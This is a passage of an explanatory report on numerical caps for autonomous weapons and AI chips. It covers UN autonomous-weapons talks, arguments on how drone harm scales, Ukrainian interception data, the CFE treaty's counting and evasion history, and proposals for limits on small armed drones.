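# Limits on the number of autonomous weapons and AI chips, and how they could be verified

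## What a limit on quantity is, and what it would apply to

A limit on quantity allows a technology but caps how many units someone may have. States have agreed on such limits for battleships, tanks and nuclear missiles. Researchers and some governments now ask whether the same approach could work for cheap drones that software can turn into autonomous weapons, and for the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Both exist in the millions and have civilian uses. A single drone or chip can do only limited harm, so the worry is about what someone could do with a great many. No treaty in force sets a numerical limit designed for either.

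### How a limit differs from a ban

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) classifies arms control measures by the stage at which they apply. Some treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to stop the underlying technology from spreading. The conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons but do not restrict the underlying technology. Other agreements regulate how armies may use a weapon in war. Limits on quantity are a separate type, and the paper's example is New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. Each side could keep building nuclear weapons but could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads. Warheads in storage did not count, which shows how much a limit's effect depends on what is counted.

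The type of rule determines what an inspector has to find. Finding one forbidden mine in a warehouse is enough to prove that a ban has been violated. If missiles are limited rather than banned, finding one doesn't prove a violation, because the owner may legally have hundreds. The inspector has to know the total, including any the owner has hidden. Evidence that a rule on use has been broken usually comes from an attack that has already happened.

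Limits on weapons have a mixed record. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, partly because everyone can understand them. Several American and Soviet treaties worked despite complicated rules about which weapons each side could build, but they needed only two parties to agree, and they restricted building in peacetime, not fighting in war. The more widely a weapon has spread, the more governments have to sign. This would make drones hard to limit, because small workshops can assemble them from parts on open sale. AI chips would be less hard to limit, because a few companies design most of them and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

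Negotiators can attach a cap at four different points:

- A possession limit applies to one holder, whether a state, a company or a person. Under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to declare them and accept monitoring.
- A stockpile ceiling applies to everything a state has. New START had one of these too: 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers on each side, deployed or not.
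- A production cap applies to what factories turn out in a given period, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- A transfer cap applies to what crosses a border. A US export rule of January 2025 would have given many countries a quota of AI chips, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

Any of these needs verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the agreement. This is hard for military AI because so much of the capability is in software, which nobody can see from outside. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, rules about features an outsider can observe (size, weight, payload, or behavior), and restrictions on computing hardware. Counting devices belongs with the last two. It lets the parties check objects instead of code, which only helps if the objects are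 a decent guide to what the code can do.

Both products are also dual-use, meaning the same item can serve civilian and military purposes, or permitted and prohibited ones. A quadcopter, for example, can film a wedding or carry a grenade. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and note that private companies and research organisations do most of the work of developing it. A treaty on drones or chips would have to take account of shops and universities, which a treaty on missiles could largely ignore.

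### Drones, and the trouble with counting autonomous ones

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Most of the small drones in the war in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers them over a video link. But the two kinds can have identical airframes, motors, batteries and explosives, and may differ only in software and a small onboard computer. A swarm is a large number of drones that coordinate with one another on a shared task. A thousand drones steered by a thousand pilots are therefore not a swarm, although they may do as much damage as one.

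Drones are already made in large numbers. Ukraine's manufacturers built about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, by the government's count, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million drones that pilots fly by video link in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Chinese officials reported that the country's makers delivered more than 3.17 million civil drones in 2023. In November 2025 the US Army Secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that the Army was buying only about 50,000 drones a year but aimed to buy at least a million over the next two to three years.

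These figures shouldn't be added together, because one is a purchasing plan, one covers civilian products, and two combine cheap quadcopters with long-range aircraft. None separates out the drones that can choose their own targets. They also stop at 2025, so present output is probably higher. They do show that drones are continually produced and used up more than they are stored. Ukraine's output averaged about 6,000 a day in 2024, and an army that uses up its drones nearly as fast as they arrive might never have many in its warehouses. A cap on production would limit such an army, but a cap on stockpiles would have little effect.

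A limit on autonomous weapons also needs an agreed unit, and the closest thing to an official definition does not provide one. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) meets under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 it agreed by consensus to describe these systems as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that only helps, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The chair of the talks held that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous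 Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In a network where one sensor spots a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, the combination that makes up the "system" can change from one attack to the next, and it may not be possible to say in advance what it will be.

That looseness may be tolerable in a rule on use, since someone can reconstruct afterwards which components took part in an attack. It is a bigger problem for a ceiling, which requires counting systems. The definition covers a combination of "one or more weapons", so 500 drones that share one targeting program could count as one system or as 500. A state with a ceiling of 1,000 would have a strong reason to prefer the first reading. A workable limit would probably have to count something cruder, such as airframes or warheads, even though many of them would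 not be part of autonomous weapons.

The definition also rests on capability. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair stated for the record that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not determine whether it meets the definition, and that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria and not adopted them. A state therefore cannot exempt its drones by describing them as reconnaissance aircraft. This approach also greatly increases the number of systems that could count. If a software update can give a drone the capability, it is unclear whether a drone that has not had the update should be counted.

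### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running large AI models. The usual example is the graphics processing unit (GPU) used in data centres. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second. NVIDIA's H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Analysts use it as a standard unit, so one H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chip provides it.

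A rough calculation shows how the two units connect and why the number of chips matters. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that chips in a real training run reach 40% of their rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an H100. Then

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

which is about 800 years of work for a single chip. Ten thousand chips working together would need about a month. (This ignores the extra difficulty of coordinating so many, and better algorithms may cut the amount of computation a given model needs.)

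The research group Epoch AI publishes widely used estimates of how many AI chips the world has, and the figure cited in 2026 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so the figure measures computing capacity, and the number of physical chips may be quite different. Epoch works largely from sales and company disclosures, so its data give a fair idea of how many chips manufacturers have sold, but not of where those chips are now.

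The ten thousand chips in the calculation are about one in every 2,000 of that total. An inspectorate that could account for 99.9% of the world's capacity would still miss enough chips for two such training runs at once. Inspectors are helped by the fact that chips last for years and, unlike munitions, are not used up when they are used. The stock therefore builds up from past production, and an accountant could in principle trace it.

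### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts particular weapons, such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States and Russia were among the major military powers that blocked one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous technology. The conference instead gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding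 framework.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two assessments of this outcome. In a Swissinfo report, campaigners call it the lowest common denominator, while a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calls it a significant step forward. The mandate supports either view. It lets the group go further than before by drafting an instrument, but the states that objected to a treaty have conceded nothing on the instrument's legal force. Stated support for a binding text is broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count reached midway through the conference, though Jurist makes the weaker claim that the 98 states support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The objectors also include states that are not among the largest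 powers. Türkiye, for example, said at the September session that the group's work should not serve as a step toward a binding instrument.

Numerical limits have hardly figured in any of this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, sets no ceiling on how many autonomous weapons a state may have, though two passages come near the subject. One would have states keep the effects of these weapons under control by restricting, among other things, the number of engagements a system can undertake on its own. That would limit what a weapon does on a mission, but a state could still own as many as it likes. The other would have states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for training and for developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary". Arms treaties often make an exception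 of this kind for small samples of a banned weapon. The passage would not have limited stocks of autonomous weapons that an army can use lawfully, which are the ones a state would buy in bulk.

Even that clause seems to have been dropped. On 3 September 2026 the chair announced that he had removed what was then paragraph 34, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left open the possibility of returning to the matter in future negotiations. Austria regretted the loss of a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing "and other issues", as did Brazil. That description and the paragraph's place in the sequence both match the stockpiling clause from December. Armenia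 had hoped for something on transfers and on the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer, but did not find it in the revised text.

The strongest critics of the draft have not asked for ceilings either. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It warns about proliferation, including to armed groups and criminals, but does not propose limiting numbers. Some writers argue that drones in large enough numbers are weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva text does not yet reflect that argument, but the new mandate leaves room for it. Any ceiling would have to be adopted by consensus, so it would need the agreement of the two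 states that Jurist names as opponents of a treaty mandate. Both are among the states with the largest drone programmes.

AI chips have no equivalent of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and the United States and China have no agreement that caps the number of either the weapons or the chips. The laws that specify quantities of chips are mainly export controls, which one government can write and withdraw on its own. Researchers have written the detailed proposals for an international limit.

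## How harm grows with the number of devices

Any limit on the number of devices is based on the assumption that ten thousand are dangerous in a way that ten are not. The best-known argument that this is true of drones comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who supports a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

### The argument from pilots

A remotely controlled weapon needs a pilot, so a group with ten pilots can fly about ten at once, however many it owns. If the weapons were autonomous and needed no pilots, the same group could launch as many as it could buy, and the size of an attack would depend more on money than on how many people were willing to take part.

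Russell (2022) concludes in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that home-made autonomous weapons pose a new danger only in large numbers. He expects small numbers of them to be much like remotely piloted weapons, and either kind might raise the casualties of a terrorist attack from tens to hundreds. Large numbers could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. In an earlier interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that if you make only small quantities, you "may as well pilot them yourself". He therefore proposes policies to stop people from accumulating or converting civilian drones in bulk.

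The step about pilots is hard to dispute, but an attacker also has to pay for, assemble, store, move and launch the weapons, and autonomy helps little with any of that. Cruise missiles and many long-range drones also fly without a pilot, to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Autonomy adds the ability to find targets, including people, that move or whose position the attacker doesn't know.

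Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, treats Russell's claim as a question of classification. Official definitions were little help because the US government alone had used 20 of them, so he asks why people set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart. He finds three reasons: they can do far more harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they injure by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones injure by ordinary means, so they don't meet the third criterion. He argues that a swarm can exceed any threshold of harm because its owner can always add more drones, although he grants that it would be less lethal than the traditional weapons. He finds that only armed, fully autonomous swarms meet the criterion of being unable to spare civilians, because software could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. He concludes that these swarms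 should count as weapons of mass destruction, in which case the treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit would apply to them.

Only the point about harm supports a limit on numbers. A drone that cannot recognise a civilian is just as indiscriminate alone as in a swarm, so that defect is a reason to ban the weapon or improve it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn suggests that using 10,000 drones against civilians might justify military intervention and that using two against a military base probably would not, but he thinks an exact threshold is likely to be impossible to establish.

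Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the danger is closer than current military use suggests. Armies still use human pilots mainly because software is bad at telling friend from enemy and at finding the weak points of armoured vehicles. Someone who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would need neither skill. He bases his argument on abilities that engineers have demonstrated separately, and expects cheap killer drones to be available to everyone within 5 to 15 years. Nobody has yet used such a weapon on a large scale, so the casualty estimates remain forecasts.

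Kallenborn thinks swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because so many defences exist that nobody could rely on a swarm getting through. Choussat thinks weak states will find them attractive for deterrence, because defences cannot cover a whole city. Which view is right depends on how well defences perform as the number of attackers grows.

### A threshold or a constant share

Suppose that defences can stop D drones in one raid, and that each drone they miss hits its target with probability p. If the attacker launches N drones, then

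expected hits = p × max(0, N − D).

The "max" means that there are no hits when N is smaller than D. With p at one half, the formula gives these results for a weaker and a stronger defence:

| Drones launched (N) | Hits if defences stop 900 | Hits if defences stop 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 550 | 250 |
| 4,000 | 1,550 | 1,250 |

Against the weaker defence, doubling a raid from 1,000 drones to 2,000 multiplies the hits by 11. Whenever N is larger than the threshold D, doubling N multiplies the hits by 2 + D/(N − D). This multiplier is very large when N is just above D, and it falls towards 2 as N grows. The stronger defence raises the threshold from 900 to 1,500, which prevents every hit from a raid of 1,000 but only about a fifth of the hits from a raid of 4,000.

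If defences work like this, a ceiling below D prevents nearly all the harm, and one slightly above it may prevent very little. Negotiators would want to know D, but armies keep it secret and it varies from place to place. D may be small for a single target. Kallenborn cites a simulation in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and about four hit it, though jamming greatly reduced the number of hits.

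Defences may instead stop a roughly constant share of incoming weapons. In ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, offers a rule of thumb that about 10% get through, so launching more means more hits. If the share is constant, doubling the size of a raid doubles the harm, and no particular number is an obvious place to set a limit.

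### Interception rates in the war in Ukraine

Russia's raids on Ukraine are the best-documented test. Russia mostly sends long-range Shahed-type drones, which explode on impact, along with decoys. These generally follow planned routes and don't coordinate as a swarm, so the raids show how defences cope with large numbers but little about autonomy. Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in looking effective. Russia publishes only the number of drones it shot down (1,336 in one night in mid-November 2026, for example), so nobody can calculate its interception rate.

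Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of Russian weapons as the raids grew during 2025. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* gives an interception rate of about 97% for January, when Russia launched about 2,600 weapons a month. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December, and the German political foundation Konrad Adenauer Foundation puts that month's interception rate at 81%. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, counted 886 hits in December, more than in November, although Russia launched fewer drones.

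The decline, which had looked like saturation, soon reversed. In March 2026 Russia launched 6,463 drones, and Ukraine reported stopping 90% of them. On the heaviest day, with nearly 1,000 drones, it reported stopping 94.6% of all aerial targets, according to the UK Defence Journal. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) records a rate of at least 89% on each of the four nights in February when Russia sent about 400 drones. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, found an average of 90.1% for June, but 93% to 96% during the major raids of mid-June and early July.

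If those raids had exceeded a fixed D, the rate should have fallen on the biggest nights. It rose instead, probably in part because the largest raids concentrated on Kyiv, which Ukraine defends heavily. Welsch finds lower rates in smaller attacks spread across several regions. Raids on Kyiv may not yet have been large enough to reach the city's D, in which case these figures cannot show what 3,000 drones in a night would do.

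The type of drone has made a clearer difference than the number. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a rate of 89% for conventional Shaheds and 66% for jet-powered ones. Russia launched 6,473 of the two types together that month, and 1,614 got through. In March a nearly identical number of launches had left only 630. (The comparison is rough, because the March total covers other drones as well, and official counts differ. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports more than 7,100 interceptions for October in categories that include decoys, against the armed forces' 4,859.)

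Ukraine's interception rate then partly recovered. It was 82% in November, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a compilation by an anonymous analyst whose figures imply about 73% for jet-powered drones and 89% for the rest. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports 77% for jet-powered drones and 91% for the rest during one week late that month.

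Ballistic missiles show something closer to a threshold, because Ukraine can stop them only with scarce and expensive interceptors. Welsch reports that Ukraine stopped 44% of them in the raid of 15 June, 17% on 2 July and none on 6 July, and he attributes the fall to depleted stocks. Here D is roughly the number of interceptors left. Cheap interceptor drones are easier to replace, which may be why interception rates for drones have held up better.

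These raids have not caused deaths on the scale Russell describes. The raid of 2 July, which combined drones with missiles, killed 30 people in Kyiv. But Shaheds don't search for people, and residents usually have some warning, so the war is a poor guide to what weapons that search for victims would do.

### Objections to the premise

Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. That loss rate makes an attack more expensive but not impossible, since an attacker who loses three drones in four can send four times as many. He also expects losses to fall as drones become autonomous, because Ukraine and Russia have defended against small drones mainly by jamming their radio links, which autonomous drones don't need. That seems right for jamming, but defenders would still have nets, guns and interceptors, and Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on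 the market before 2020.

Defences are also improving. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the share of downed Shaheds that fell to interceptor drones had doubled in four months. This is not the overall interception rate, despite the headline. His goal is to stop 95% of airborne targets. Choussat replies that defences need to be in place over a whole city before an attack, while the attacker can study them and choose where to strike. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. Interceptor drones gave Ukraine the advantage in spring, but jet-powered attack drones had eroded much of it by autumn. A ceiling based on the current value of D would probably be out of date after three years of negotiation.

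Transport and launch may be a tighter constraint than either of these. Small drones have short ranges, so something larger has to bring them close to the target, and air defences, customs officers or the police have a chance to stop it. The main counterexample is Ukraine's operation of June 2025. Welsch recounts that Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, brought them deep into Russia and struck four military airfields at once. The operation showed that a large country can fail to notice such a shipment. However, it took a state intelligence service to deliver 117 drones, and Russell's argument is about thousands or millions.

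A more basic objection is that anyone who wants to kill many people already has easier ways to do it. Trucks and rifles are cheap, and one person can use them without engineering skill or long preparation that might attract attention. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) replies that these weapons don't scale. A million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them, and those soldiers need something like a whole state to support them, while a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

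This is a good answer for very large attacks but a weak one for smaller attacks. Someone who wants to kill dozens of people will probably still use a truck, whatever the limit on drones. The claim that a few people would be enough is also doubtful, because secretly buying, testing and storing even ten thousand weapons is a big undertaking. A group that could manage it would look more like a militia with a foreign sponsor than a terrorist cell. Choussat expects the United States and China to acquire such weapons first, and he thinks weaker states would gain the most from them. If so, the stocks that matter most at first are those held by states and the armed groups they supply.

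### Why the number of AI chips matters

AI chips can cause harm indirectly, through the computation that many of them do together. More chips can increase the danger by allowing a larger training run or by running more copies of a finished model.

Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, but each reduction in a model's errors tends to require several times as much computation as the one before. Doubling the number of chips therefore usually brings a moderate improvement. The effect would be more sudden if a dangerous ability appeared only above a certain scale of training. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict where such thresholds lie, so it is hard to base a limit on them.

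A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. If one copy takes eight chips, then 80 chips run 10 copies and 80,000 chips run 10,000. One copy can usually work on many tasks at once, so the chips can handle more tasks than there are copies. The closest parallel to Russell's argument is that an organisation that relies on AI can add workers just by adding chips, without having to find and train a person for each one.

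How much harm the extra copies can do depends on the task. If they are writing fraudulent messages, ten times as many copies produce about ten times as many messages. Other tasks need only one success, such as finding a flaw that lets an attacker into a computer system. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of M attempts succeeds is

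1 − (1 − q)^M.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (q), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with a hundred attempts and 63% with a thousand, and success is almost certain with ten thousand. Real gains would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. Extra copies also help little with work whose steps must be done in order.

A limit on chips affects these two dangers differently. It can prevent a large training run, but taking chips away after the run doesn't remove the model. The number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has at that moment, so a limit can still reduce it after the model exists.

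### When a count is a good proxy for danger

Counting works best when the devices are similar, each can do only a little harm, and an attacker would need many of them at once. In Ukraine in October 2026, a jet-powered drone was about three times as likely to get through as a conventional one, so a ceiling that counted each as one drone would have missed most of the difference. Chips can be counted in H100-equivalents, which correct for differences in speed. Drones have no such accepted unit, although Kallenborn notes that any measure of a swarm's danger would have to combine the number of drones with the type of weapon they carry. Counting is also less useful if new software can make each device much more dangerous.

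For some purposes, one or two devices are enough. Kallenborn considers a single drone better suited to assassination than a swarm, because the target is less likely to see it coming, and Russell fears that autonomy will make such killings harder to trace. Two drones grounded flights at London's Gatwick airport for 30 hours. If a drone carries a chemical or biological agent, most of the danger comes from the agent, which governments already ban.

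The clearest case of an AI system that could do harm with few chips is a dangerous model that has been leaked or stolen, since a single server may be enough to run it. Some specialised models, including ones used in biology, also need far fewer chips to train than the largest language models. To stop either, a limit on the number of chips would have to be so low that it would cover a great many ordinary users, so governments would have to control the models themselves.

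## Ceilings on armed drones held by states

The closest model for a ceiling on armed drones is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in Paris in November 1990. It capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A drone treaty could borrow many of the CFE's procedures, although negotiators designed them for large weapons that last for decades.

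### How the CFE treaty counted weapons

The treaty was meant to prevent surprise attacks and large offensives, so it limited five kinds of equipment that an invading army would need. The ceilings below come from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The Soviet figures are those the Soviet Union declared the day before the signing, and come from a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

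| Category | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one state | Soviet declaration, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,330 |

The Soviet Union alone had more tanks than its whole alliance could keep. States had 40 months to get rid of their surplus, mostly by destroying or converting it. Each state announced its own maximum in every category and could raise it later, but if that would take the alliance over its ceiling, an ally had to lower its own maximum by the same amount.

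The negotiators defined what counted mostly by features that an inspector could see or measure. A tracked battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres. They also listed existing models by name, and every version of a listed tank counted, so an inspector who recognised a T-72 did not need to know its intended use. The exemptions included equipment still in the factory, awaiting export or used only for research.

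Every year, each state told the others how many items it had, of what type and where, and inspectors then checked a sample. After the reductions, each state had to accept a number of inspections per year equal to 15% of its declared units and depots. Other states could use part of that quota to inspect undeclared places. A team of up to nine people gave 36 hours' notice before entering the country, and could bring binoculars, cameras and tape measures. The Soviet Union declared about 71,600 items in fewer than 1,000 units and depots, an average of a little over 70 large machines at each. A team could count that many on foot in the 48 hours it had.

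### Evasion, and the end of the treaty

The first dispute began less than a week after the treaty was signed. It concerned more than 50,000 pieces of equipment that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, where no limit would apply, during the last months of negotiation. The move was legal because no country had signed the treaty yet. *The CFE Treaty*, a congressional document, attributes the move partly to Soviet withdrawals from eastern Europe and partly to the military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment.

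American officials first suspected that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, US intelligence had cut that estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000. The first estimate was about ten times too high, even though the items were large objects such as tanks and artillery pieces.

A dispute over which forces the treaty covered was harder to settle. The Soviet military had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and given other equipment to a new coastal defence force and to the troops guarding its nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that these forces were exempt. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of reassigned items at 6,289. The United States and others held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals.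 Russia inherited the promise, missed the 1995 deadline and obtained an extension to 2000.

If a ceiling covered only the armed forces' drones, a state could evade it by assigning drones to its police, border guards or intelligence services, which also fly them. The ceiling would therefore have to apply to the state as a whole.

Russia also came to resent the treaty's limits on how much equipment it could keep in active units on its northern and southern flanks. Negotiators had agreed on these limits before the Soviet Union broke up. In 1993 the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded a revision so that he could field another mechanised division on the flanks.

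Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and withdrew from the treaty in 2023. Meanwhile, other members continued to exchange data. The UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) records that Ukraine declared 1,818 tanks and 2,800 artillery pieces that year. NATO's members suspended the treaty in December 2023. The US State Department, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said that suspension would remove "restrictions that impact planning, deployments, and exercises".

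The treaty ended because its largest member was no longer willing to be bound by it, and the others then saw no reason to restrict themselves. Inspectors could still count tanks at the time, so better verification of drones would not solve that problem.

### When a small drone counts as a fighter jet

If the treaty had survived, its ceiling on combat aircraft would also have worked badly for drones. Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, point out that the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft mentions neither a crew nor a minimum mass. Any armed aeroplane counts, so a drone with a one-metre wingspan would use up as much of the ceiling as a fighter jet. The treaty's definition of a tank avoids this problem by excluding tracked vehicles below 16.5 tonnes.

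If every drone Ukraine made in 2024 had counted as a combat aircraft, about 20 hours of production would have reached the single-state ceiling of 5,150. Altmann and Suter think that armed forces are unlikely to accept such a limit, and that large numbers of small armed drones would therefore endanger the treaty or any successor unless its members changed the definitions.

Altmann and Suter extend the point to drones with rotors, but the treaty caps only attack helicopters, which must have guided weapons and an integrated aiming system. A quadcopter that drops an unguided grenade would probably fall outside the ceiling. It is also unclear whether one-way attack drones count as aircraft, because they have wings but destroy themselves on impact like missiles, which the treaty does not limit. The treaty could therefore limit one drone but not another that does the same damage, depending on their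 shape.

Adding a minimum mass would reserve the ceiling for real fighter jets, but states could then have unlimited small drones. The remaining option is to give small drones their own category and ceiling.

### Altmann and Suter's five options

Altmann and Suter do recommend such a ceiling, but only as the last of five measures. They rank the measures by how much each would cover, and suggest that states fall back on the next one if they cannot agree:

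1. A ban on weapons of any size that attack autonomously without meaningful human control.
2. A ban on swarms of autonomous armed systems, whatever the size of each drone or vehicle.
3. Limits on armed swarms, for example on the number of drones and on their size, range and weapons.
4. A minimum size for armed drones, such as 2 metres in wingspan, length or overall rotor diameter, and a minimum diameter for missiles, such as 69 millimetres.
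5. Numerical limits on how many small and very small armed drones and missiles each state may hold, using the CFE treaty as a model but applying worldwide.

The measures also differ in how easily inspectors could check them. A ban on autonomous attack covers the most but is hard to check by inspection, because the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Altmann and Suter propose that states keep secure records to prove afterwards that a person controlled each attack. Inspectors could check a minimum size or a numerical limit without examining software. The minimum size is easier to check, because a single undersized drone proves a violation, while a numerical limit requires a full count.

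The minimum size in the fourth measure would ban smaller weapons and allow larger ones. The reasoning is that small weapons are easier to smuggle and to use covertly, so if states never developed them, terrorists would be less likely to obtain sophisticated versions.

A threshold of 2 metres would ban many of the drones armies now rely on. Altmann and Suter give the small American Switchblade a wingspan of 0.69 metres and the Russian Lancet about 1 metre, while the DJI Mavic, a hobby quadcopter that Ukrainian units have converted to drop explosives, measures 0.38 metres across. The Shahed-136, with a wingspan of 2.5 metres, would remain legal. Ukraine would have to give up most of its short-range drones, while Russia could keep launching Shaheds at Ukrainian cities.

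If states reject a threshold of 2 metres, Altmann and Suter suggest 0.2 metres, their upper limit for "very small" drones. This would be easier to accept because almost nobody would have to give anything up. Of the 152 types of small drone in their May 2021 database, 24 were armed, and none of those was smaller than 0.2 metres. The lower threshold would stop states from developing insect-sized weapons but would not limit the drones that already exist in large numbers. Altmann and Suter also mention 0.1 metres as a last resort, but concede that it would not significantly limit what non-state groups could do.

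The fifth measure is the only one that would limit a state's total stock of small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous or fly in swarms. It therefore matters more than its place at the bottom suggests for harm that depends on the number of drones.

### Scoring a swarm

Limiting swarms requires a way to compare a few powerful drones with many weak ones. Altmann and Suter cite Kallenborn's idea of a "swarm score", which would combine the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions. Kallenborn suggests adapting the firepower scores used in war games, which combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. The score would ignore the defences a swarm might meet and any forces supporting it, so that analysts could use it to compare swarms within and between states.

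Kallenborn doesn't supply a formula, any weights or a threshold. He also had a different purpose, which was to decide when an autonomous swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction. But one could apply the same method to everything a state owns. The simplest version would be

score = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …,

where n is the number of drones of each type and w is the weight, or points, that each drone of that type receives.

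Consider two invented arsenals. Arsenal A has 100,000 quadcopters that each carry 0.5 kg of explosive over 10 km. Arsenal B has 3,000 larger drones that each carry 50 kg over 1,000 km. The weights in this table are also invented, and serve only as an illustration:

| Points for each drone | Score of A | Score of B | Larger arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3,000 | A |
| (explosive in kg)^(2/3) | 63,000 | 40,700 | A |
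| explosive in kg | 50,000 | 150,000 | B |
| explosive in kg × range in km | 500,000 | 150,000,000 | B |

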